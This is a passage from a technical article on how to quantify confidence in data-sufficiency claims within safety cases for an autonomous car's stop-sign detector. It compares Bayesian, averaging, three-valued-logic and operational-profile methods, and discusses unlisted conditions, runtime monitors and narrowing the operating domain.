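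0.9 × 0.99⁴ + 0.1 × 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88.

This is higher than the 81% for independent claims, because the failures tend to occur together. Bloomfield and Rushby expected reasonable estimates to lie between the sum of doubts and the product, but here the correct answer is above both.

Because the claims share a common cause, finding that one is false lowers confidence in the others. If a reviewer discovers that the data is incomplete, the probability that the team understood the driving conditions falls from 90% to 18%, and the probability of each of the other claims falls from 95% to about 66%. If the claims were independent, those probabilities would stay at 95%. A team that finds one serious gap should therefore recheck the other claims.

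Claims can also conflict. For example, adding synthetic rain to a dataset can make it more complete but weaken the case that it is relevant. A team that doesn't know how its claims depend on each other should use the 80% figure.

The probabilities in a network are hard to obtain. Nobody has measured the 59% in this example, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in their own example, which concerns software testing, were "plucked from the air". There, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for deciding whether a test result is correct is poor. Requiring a specification that people can test well lowers this to 13%. Although the figures are invented, building the network shows what to examine. For the stop-sign detector, the labels determine whether a test result is correct, so a similar network would show the need to examine label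 errors.

### How NASA researchers tested twelve proposals

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Proponents had mostly supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that one such example cannot show that a method is trustworthy, though a single implausible answer would be a reason to doubt it.

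They first tried to reproduce each published example, then changed it to see whether the answer remained sensible. Where possible, they kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could easily dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The papers for two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for modification.

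In six methods, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for another. In one counterexample with 21 hazards, the evidence strongly suggested that the team had not eliminated one of them, but the calculated support for the claim that it had dealt with them all fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. A data argument could go wrong in the same way if excellent labels made up for having no images of rain.

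Three methods were sensitive to how the analyst divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway treated 19 of the 21 hazards as one, support fell from 0.77 to 0.08, though the system and the evidence had not changed.

The counterexample most relevant to completeness involves an argument that a system is safe because the team has eliminated every hazard on its list. The original example assumed 85% confidence that the list was complete and calculated 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway changed the confidence in the list to 99.9% and then to 0.1%, confidence in safety came out at 90.0% and then 86.4%. With this method, a stop-sign team could be almost certain that its list omitted something important and still report high confidence in safety.

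Another method rated a hazard log as highly trustworthy even though the two engineers who had compiled and checked it were incompetent. The method's questions included whether the engineers were independent and whether information about their competence was available, and the answer to both was yes.

There was little supporting evidence. Researchers had compared one method's results with the judgements of 31 master's students, but they had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. In a survey of 21 safety experts about another method, 13 agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway note that such opinions do not measure accuracy.

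They conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system unless there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They don't claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether insignificant changes to an argument leave the result unchanged, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

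### The 2025 method for Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the claims in an argument relate to each other. Four claims at 95% can then give very different results:

| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and all are needed | 1 − 4 × 0.05 | 80% |
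| Independent, and all are needed | 0.95⁴ | 81% |
| All are needed, and each is judged assuming the previous ones are true | 0.95 × 0.965 × 0.975 × 0.981 | 88% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 95% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Maximum | 95% |
| Independent ways of supporting the same conclusion | 1 − 0.05⁴ | 99.999% |

The third row uses probabilities from the Bayesian network above. The last row would suit a team with several independent checks of its labels, since one check can catch what another misses. That row would be badly wrong for the four data claims, because accurate labels don't compensate for a lack of data from rainy conditions.

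Averaging confidence across the four properties is an easier mistake to make, because they look like separate parts of the problem. Suppose confidence is 99% for relevance, accuracy and balance, and 60% for completeness. The average is 89%, but the probability that all four claims are true can't exceed 60%. Averaging makes sense when the parts are separate situations the car might be in, such as day and night, and each is weighted by its contribution to the risk. For the claim that the data meets all its requirements, the team should use one of the first three rows.

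Bloomfield and Rushby say their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, mainly because nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. If the evidence suggests that a hazard remains, the reviewers reject the argument before any calculation.

This deals with extreme cases, but a reviewer might accept a claim as true while being only 80% confident in it. If the other three data claims are at 99%, the average is 94%, which can still hide the weak one. Most of the protection comes from the reviewers' judgement, which people using the older methods could also rely on.

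Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer to the hazard-list counterexample. They treat the completeness of the list as a side-claim, a condition that must be true for the reasoning to work, and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence that the team has eliminated the listed hazards, 85% confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% gives 0.09%. If the stop-sign team is only 70% confident that its list contains the conditions that matter, its 81% confidence in the four data claims becomes 57% overall.

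Dividing a claim into parts can change the average confidence even when the division is natural. This weakens one reply to the objection about dividing up hazards, which is that the objection is contrived because a good argument divides naturally into parts. Completeness for the stop-sign data, for example, divides naturally into six conditions. Suppose confidence is 50% for accuracy and 95% for everything else. Averaging the four properties gives 84%, but replacing completeness with six separate claims raises the average to 90%. The team can avoid this by dividing completeness's original weight among the six claims.

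Bloomfield and Rushby checked the counterexamples themselves, using their own formulas. The NASA survey appeared nine years before their report, so it couldn't test their method. The report doesn't describe any trial in which independent assessors apply the method to the same argument, or any comparison with accident records. Until such tests show that the results are trustworthy, Graydon and Holloway's conclusion should apply to this method too.

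### Tracking uncertainty without probabilities

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses no probabilities. The paper, by researchers led by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, treats each claim as true, false or uncertain. A reviewer may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points clearly in one direction, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from a trusted source and a sound method. The reviewer must also have looked for evidence against the claim.

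The claim that the data meets its requirements is uncertain if completeness is uncertain, even when relevance, accuracy and balance are true. The claim is also uncertain when all four are true but nobody knows whether the list of conditions is adequate. Other evidence, however strong, can't make up for either uncertainty.

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a machine learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool matched human experts on the test images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person. This doubt alone makes it uncertain whether the tool is as good as a physical inspection.

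The method doesn't distinguish a small uncertainty from a large one. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it, and that any remaining uncertainty should prompt more work. This is a demanding standard for a detector that works on open roads. But they let a team treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if the team can enforce the claim, or detect when it becomes false and respond. For example, the team could assume that the car never drives in dense fog if the team can reliably ensure this. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

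### Why doubt can dominate the risk

Confidence in a claim affects how much risk we should expect, though it is different from the probability that the system fails. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that assessing risk properly requires a number for confidence. Suppose a team has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on each demand is below y, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to work, such as when a car approaches a stop sign.

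With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the chance of failure is at most y. With probability x the claim is false, and in the worst case the system always fails. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001, the worst-case failure probability is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 ≈ 0.011. This is about eleven times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming a limit of 0.0001 with the same confidence would only reduce the worst case to 0.0101. Keeping the limit at 0.001 and raising the confidence to 99.9% would reduce it to 0.002.

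More testing can reduce some kinds of doubt. About 4,600 independent approaches without a failure support the original claim with 99% confidence, and twice as many raise that to 99.99%. But if there is a 1% chance that the test roads differ from real ones in some important way, the worst case stays above 0.01 however many tests the team runs on them. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain necessary because so much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge.

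If the claim about failures depended entirely on the four data claims, and the team were only 80% confident that all four were true, the worst case would be about 0.20. The team therefore needs evidence about the detector that doesn't depend on the same data.

The worst case is often far too pessimistic, because a detector that misses its target may still find most signs. Bloomfield and Rushby's more general formula replaces the assumption of certain failure with an estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. If the car would fail at no more than 10% of signs in that case, the overall limit is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002. But the team needs to justify the 10% without relying on the argument that may be wrong.

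For ordinary software, engineers can argue that the program has no faults. If they are 90% confident that it has no dangerous faults, and know that a faulty version would fail on at most 1% of demands, the failure probability is at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This reasoning doesn't work for the stop-sign detector because nobody expects it to be free of faults. Its requirement allows it to miss signs in 5% of frames.

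### Comparing where to spend effort

Rough numbers can help a team decide what to do next. Suppose it estimates its doubt about the data's completeness at 10% and its doubt about accuracy at 3%. A week of recording data in the rain would halve the doubt about completeness, removing 5 percentage points, while a week of checking labels would halve the doubt about accuracy, removing 1.5. The team should therefore record first, and this is still the right choice if both estimates are twice as high as they should be.

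Barrett and colleagues recommend ranking doubts in a similar way, by how much they affect confidence and the logic of the argument, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work they would take to resolve. They found it difficult to get credible numbers but thought that trying improved the safety case. They also had language models play the role of experts estimating probabilities, partly because other people could reproduce the results. But Graydon and Holloway point out that a method can be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything, for example if its result is always medium confidence.

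Numbers can also show that a claim is far too strong. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalls how Bev Littlewood questioned Airbus's sales talk in the 1980s, which claimed that its electronic flight controls had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. To support that figure with 99% confidence by testing alone, Airbus would have needed about 4.6 billion flights without such a failure. Strigini argues that writing out the probabilistic argument can lead people to a more modest claim that they can support, and show them what evidence they need.

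What a team can't get from these calculations is a condition it has never considered, such as stop signs in front of red walls.

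## How much a data claim adds to a safety claim

We can judge a data claim by how much it limits the rate at which the car misses stop signs on real roads, or helps a team limit that rate in other ways.

### The acceptance condition and the measured failure rate

The condition that Burton and Herd set for an acceptably safe model in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* depends on how often each input occurs in use. If p(i) is the probability of input *i* in the operational design domain (ODD), we can write the condition as

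(sum of p(i) over inputs that satisfy the assumptions and whose outputs meet the guarantee) ÷ (sum of p(i) over all inputs that satisfy the assumptions) ≥ acceptance criterion.

For the stop-sign detector, an input could be one whole approach to a sign. The assumptions might include a clean lens, the guarantee might be that the detector finds the sign in time for the car to stop, and the criterion might be that it does so in 99.99% of approaches.

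Since nobody knows p(i) for every input, a team can calculate only

measured failure rate = failures in the test data ÷ samples in the test data.

Burton and Herd call the difference between this rate and the actual one an "assurance gap". One cause is that the measured rate gives every sample the same weight. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of signs in dry weather and 2% in rain. In a city where it rains on 1% of approaches, it misses about 0.12% of signs. In a city where it rains on 20%, it misses 0.48%, about four times the rate, although the detector and the coverage of its data are the same.

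The team may also measure something other than the guarantee, such as mean average precision, and have to infer from it whether the guarantee holds. The team has to extrapolate from the inputs it tested to those it didn't, and the roads may change after the test. The condition also leaves out inputs that violate the assumptions. If the assumptions include a clean lens, misses through a dirty lens don't count against the model, and somebody else has to keep the lens clean.

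*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines failure probability in much the same way, and calls a careful description of how often inputs occur "a key requirement when defining the ODD". The stop-sign list doesn't meet this requirement because it includes four levels of rain but no frequency for any of them.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

The probability with which each kind of input occurs in use is called the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built a method around it for classifiers. They divide the input space into small regions and calculate

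λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ,

where λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from region *i*, wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in that region, and λ is the overall probability of a misclassification. They call the regions cells, but these are tiny neighbourhoods of pixel values, far smaller than the cells of an attribute list. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into regions so small that all inputs in a region should have the same correct label. The size comes from the shortest distance between two examples with different labels.
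2. Estimate each wᵢ by smoothing the distribution of the collected data. This assumes that the team collected its data in the proportions that occur in use.
3. Estimate each λᵢ by testing the model on random inputs from the region. If the region contains labelled data, that supplies the correct label. If it contains none, the model's own majority vote does. If it contains conflicting labels, λᵢ is set to 1.
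4. Add up the products and calculate an upper confidence limit for the total.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on three sets of points in a square, where they could examine every region. One set came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, in which the points could stand for red and green traffic lights, and the other two were synthetic.

| Dataset | Regions | Error on test points | Average λᵢ, unweighted | Weighted total λ |
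|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, weighting raised the estimate by 64%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common. An unweighted average would have made the model look safer.

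The test errors are harder to explain. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error estimates the same probability as the weighted total, and the two should differ only by chance. Yet the test error is nearly four times the weighted total for the Siemens data and nearly ten times for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low regional averages as a sign that the models are robust. Another possible reason is the vote in step 3. If a model gets 95% of an empty region wrong, the vote treats the wrong answer as correct and the method records an error rate of 5%. This would fit the table, where the gap is widest for sparse data and narrowest for dense data. Heavy smoothing in step 2 could also contribute. The upper confidence limit for the Siemens data, 0.4899%, doesn't account for either problem, because it allows only for random error in the estimates.

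For images, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can examine them all. Dong and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers (8 for handwritten digits, 16 for small colour photographs) and estimated the operational profile from those. They then tested randomly selected regions, each around an image in the dataset. A condition that no image in the dataset shows therefore adds nothing to the total, however common or dangerous it is.

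They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and oil barrels, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of sign, including stop signs. The estimates stabilised as they sampled more regions. On the wheeled robot, training the model to resist small disturbances cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large drop can make a model less reliable overall. The assessment covers only classification, so a team building a stop-sign detector would still need to assess how accurately it locates signs and how soon it detects them.

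Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the operational profile of complex inputs is hard to learn from sparse data, and that developers often balance their data on purpose, which breaks the assumption in step 2. They also treat all the estimates as independent, which they admit is hard to justify in practice. They expect the problem to be easier for self-driving cars because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving.

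More recent work still depends on the operational profile. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats false positives and false negatives as separate unknowns and searches for the prior beliefs that would least support a reliability claim. This is a cautious way to use road data, but it treats each use of the classifier as a draw from a stable operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to language models and distinguishes reliability from safety.

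### The term for unlisted conditions

A team can use the same sum with the cells of its attribute list, where wᵢ is how often a combination such as heavy rain in the dark occurs. The weights then have to add up to 1, which they do only if the list includes everything that matters. To allow for omissions, let *u* be the share of approaches that involve a condition missing from the list, such as a red wall behind the sign. Then

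total failure rate = (1 − *u*) × failure rate in listed conditions + *u* × failure rate in unlisted conditions.

With invented figures, suppose the car fails to recognise a sign on 0.0001 of approaches in listed conditions. Unlisted conditions occur on 0.1% of approaches, and there it fails on 0.2 of them. The total is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003.

Two thirds of the failures come from conditions missing from the list, although those conditions affect only one approach in a thousand. The formula resembles the x + y − xy bound on failure, except that *u* is a proportion of events on the road and *x* is a degree of doubt.

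Coverage does not limit *u* or the associated failure rate. The team's images could fill all 1,728 cells whether one sign in a thousand or one in ten had a red wall behind it, and whether the detector missed 1% of those signs or all of them.

The fleet of 5,000 driverless cars passes 100,000 stop signs a day, 20 per car. At a failure rate of 0.0003, the cars miss 30 signs a day, 20 of them in unlisted conditions. If one miss in 200 ends in a collision, that is about 55 collisions a year. If the team collected enough data to cut the failure rate in listed conditions to a tenth of its current value, the cars would still miss 21 signs a day. The team would do slightly better by identifying half of the unlisted approaches and reducing their failure rate to the rate for listed conditions, which would leave 20 misses a day.

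The one-in-200 figure is also invented, and a real team would have to justify it. Dong and colleagues suggest using a fault tree to estimate how often a wrong classification leads to an accident. A team can also work backwards through the tree, from a tolerable accident rate to a limit for the classifier. Dong and colleagues think the performance of human drivers is a promising source for the tolerable rate, but they found little data on human performance in underwater inspection.

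### What each data claim contributes to the sum

If the data is sufficient for its stated requirements, the team isn't wasting its time trying to train a detector on images that can't produce a suitable one. But the claim doesn't limit any term in the sum, and once a particular detector has passed independent tests, the claim is no longer needed to show that a suitable model is possible. It still has some value for inputs that fall between the tested ones, since good training data is a reason to expect the detector to do well on those too.

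Later stages of AMLAS also depend on the data. Paterson and colleagues describe developers training many candidate detectors and using the internal test data to choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false reports. If that data has no signs in front of red walls, the developers can end up choosing a detector that fails on all such signs. They then have to shrink the chosen detector to fit the car's smaller computer, storing its weights less precisely, and repeat the verification there. A gap in the verification data would leave the same weakness undetected both times.

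A claim of relative completeness adds more to the safety claim, provided it is about the test data. If it is true, the test data include every listed combination, so the team can estimate a failure rate for each and weight it properly. How useful these estimates are depends on the number of samples. The 59 error-free images per cell in the earlier calculation support a limit of 5%, but a limit of 0.01% would require about 30,000 independent approaches per cell, or about 52 million for the whole list. A dataset can therefore be complete by any ordinary standard and still be hundreds of times too small to show that each cell meets the acceptance criterion.

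The claim that gaps are tolerable can put an upper limit on some terms without any test data. If a gap occurs on a share *g* of approaches, it adds at most *g* to the failure rate, even if the detector misses every sign. A gap that occurs on one approach in a million adds at most 0.1 misses a day for the fleet, and the team can reasonably leave it. Dense fog on 0.05% of approaches could add 50 a day, more than all the other misses together, so the team would need to test the detector in fog or keep the cars out of it. The team also has to judge small gaps together, because a hundred gaps of one in a million each could add ten misses a day. This calculation requires a frequency for every gap, so it can't be done if any are recorded only as "rare".

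### Evidence for what the data claims leave out

None of the three claims limits the unlisted term, so the team needs other evidence for it. Tests on a random sample of real approaches include unlisted conditions at their natural frequency. In the invented example, 20,000 independent approaches would produce six failures on average, while the team's results for listed conditions predict two. The excess would suggest that the list is incomplete, and the engineers could look for what the extra failures have in common. Counting new conditions in field events, as in the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough figure for *u*.

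The tests have to match the car's own setting. Bloomfield and colleagues say that results on a general dataset can support a claim about how quickly a detector processes images, but are unlikely to support one about how good its predictions are in a specific application. They list "Metrics fail to adequately measure safety" among the defeaters for a learned sensor, and suggest linking each metric to the hazard analysis.

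Redundant sensing can catch failures whatever their cause. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two different cameras and algorithms that each find 85% of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle only 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2% of the time. They add that this figure depends on conditions such as the weather, and that a safety case should use the worst case if possible. Suppose that low sun blinds both cameras on 5% of occasions and that their other failures are independent. If each camera still finds 85% of vehicles overall, both miss the same vehicle about 6% of the time rather than 2%. Independence is most doubtful in unlisted conditions, because nobody has checked how they affect either camera. A map of known stop signs doesn't depend on light, though it can be out of date.

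A monitor that runs while the car is driving could recognise an unfamiliar input and make the car slow down. Paterson and colleagues want such monitors to match the description of the operating environment. This brings back the problem with the list, since a monitor built to check rain, fog and light will not react to a red wall. A monitor that compares new images with the training data avoids this in principle. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) tested one, called SafeML, on images that a classifier had misclassified, and it flagged them as unlike the training images of the predicted class. The differences were statistically significant but very small, so the monitor might also flag many correctly classified images.

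False alarms matter because unnecessary braking can cause a crash. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of approaches would slow the fleet's cars 1,000 times a day. Another danger is that a monitor can reject a correct detection, as SMIRK's safety cage did with a construction worker.

Paterson and colleagues also recommend monitoring over a longer period to check whether the safety requirements are still right. They describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that had gone through AMLAS. Once it was in use, people discovered that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The design team had not identified this hazard and had to revisit its hazard analysis. The case shows that such monitoring can find hazards missing from a list, but only after the system is in use, when patients or road users may be exposed to them.

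### A factory site and a city

The remaining option is to narrow the domain, which changes how much the data claims add to the safety claim. For example, a driverless shuttle might carry parts around a fenced factory site at 15 km/h, only in daylight, past the same six stop signs.

| | Factory shuttle | Car in city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and backgrounds | Six, which the team can photograph in every permitted condition | Thousands, including temporary signs |
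| How often each condition occurs | The operator can log every trip | The team has to estimate it from sample drives |
| Unlisted conditions | Site staff can prevent many of them, for example by asking before they paint a wall | Other people create new ones without telling anybody |
| When the detector fails | The shuttle can stop at six fixed points anyway | The car needs another way to know that a sign is there |

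An attribute list for a city predicts what the car will meet, whereas the list for the factory site is partly a set of rules that the operator can enforce, so data that is complete relative to the site's list is much closer to being complete outright. Testing is also easier on the site. At 300 approaches a day, the shuttle would complete 10,000 in about five weeks, and if it missed no signs, the team could claim a failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Repeated images of one sign are a weakness in a city car's data, but they are less of a problem for the shuttle because it will meet those same six signs in service. However, five weeks of testing in summer would not cover winter conditions.

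Low speed also helps. With the half-second reaction time and wet-road braking assumed earlier, the shuttle stops in about 4 metres, compared with 60 metres for a car at 72 km/h.

Burton and Herd cite a published case of this kind, a safety argument for a learned function that controls a car's chassis. They consider it convincing because the function was simple and its developers could establish the relevant properties of both the model and the environment with high certainty. They think a convincing argument may also be possible when only one side is uncertain, as when a well-understood system operates in a complicated environment or an opaque neural network performs a simple, well-defined task. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they say a convincing argument is "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies".

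A deep network that interprets city traffic seems to belong in that last group. That judgment dates from 2023, and methods have improved since. The UN rules of June 2026 now require manufacturers of driverless vehicles to make a safety argument, but that doesn't mean anybody can meet the requirement on city streets. Burton and Herd recommend starting with tight restrictions and lifting them as evidence from operation accumulates. Each time the operator lifts one, *u* can rise, because the old list was written for a narrower set of conditions. The team would need to review the list before relying on earlier results.

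### Disagreement about what the claims are worth

The people who develop these methods regard data claims as necessary but not sufficient. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems and call for further forms of verification. Dong and colleagues agree with earlier work that credible safety cases "require a heterogeneous approach". Burton and Herd expect statistical evidence to rest on qualitative assumptions, including some about the data, and think teams should state how uncertain those assumptions are.

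The best argument for this view is that test results are hard to interpret without a data claim. If a detector finds every sign in 10,000 images but nobody knows what weather the images show, the team can't tell which failure rates it has measured or how to weight them. A reviewer who rejected every claim about data would therefore have to reject the test results too.

Critics on the other side think that safety cases can record effort more than safety. Haddon-Cave's complaint about paperwork in the Nimrod review and Leveson's complaint about one-sided evidence concerned whole safety cases. Applying them to data claims is an inference, but they fit much of the evidence for those claims. A data generation log records what the team did, and a labeller's training certificate shows that he attended a course. A team could have both in order for a dataset with no examples of stop signs in heavy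 rain.

We can test each document by asking whether it would have been different if the data had been dangerously deficient. A count of heavy-rain images, with a check of the tags, passes this test for heavy rain, because a shortage would have produced a low count. The count would have been the same if the data had been deficient in red walls, and the training certificate would have been the same in either case. By this test, the critics are right about much of the paperwork, but not about counts and test results for each condition, which can be poor and lead a team to change its plans.

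There is little evidence on whether better data claims lead to fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues say that published applications, including systems for sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, give some evidence that teams can apply AMLAS. They are still evaluating whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case. A method could meet both criteria without affecting the failure rate. To test for an effect, researchers could ask independent reviewers to grade the data claims for several detectors before deployment, then compare the grades with how often each detector missed signs on the road.
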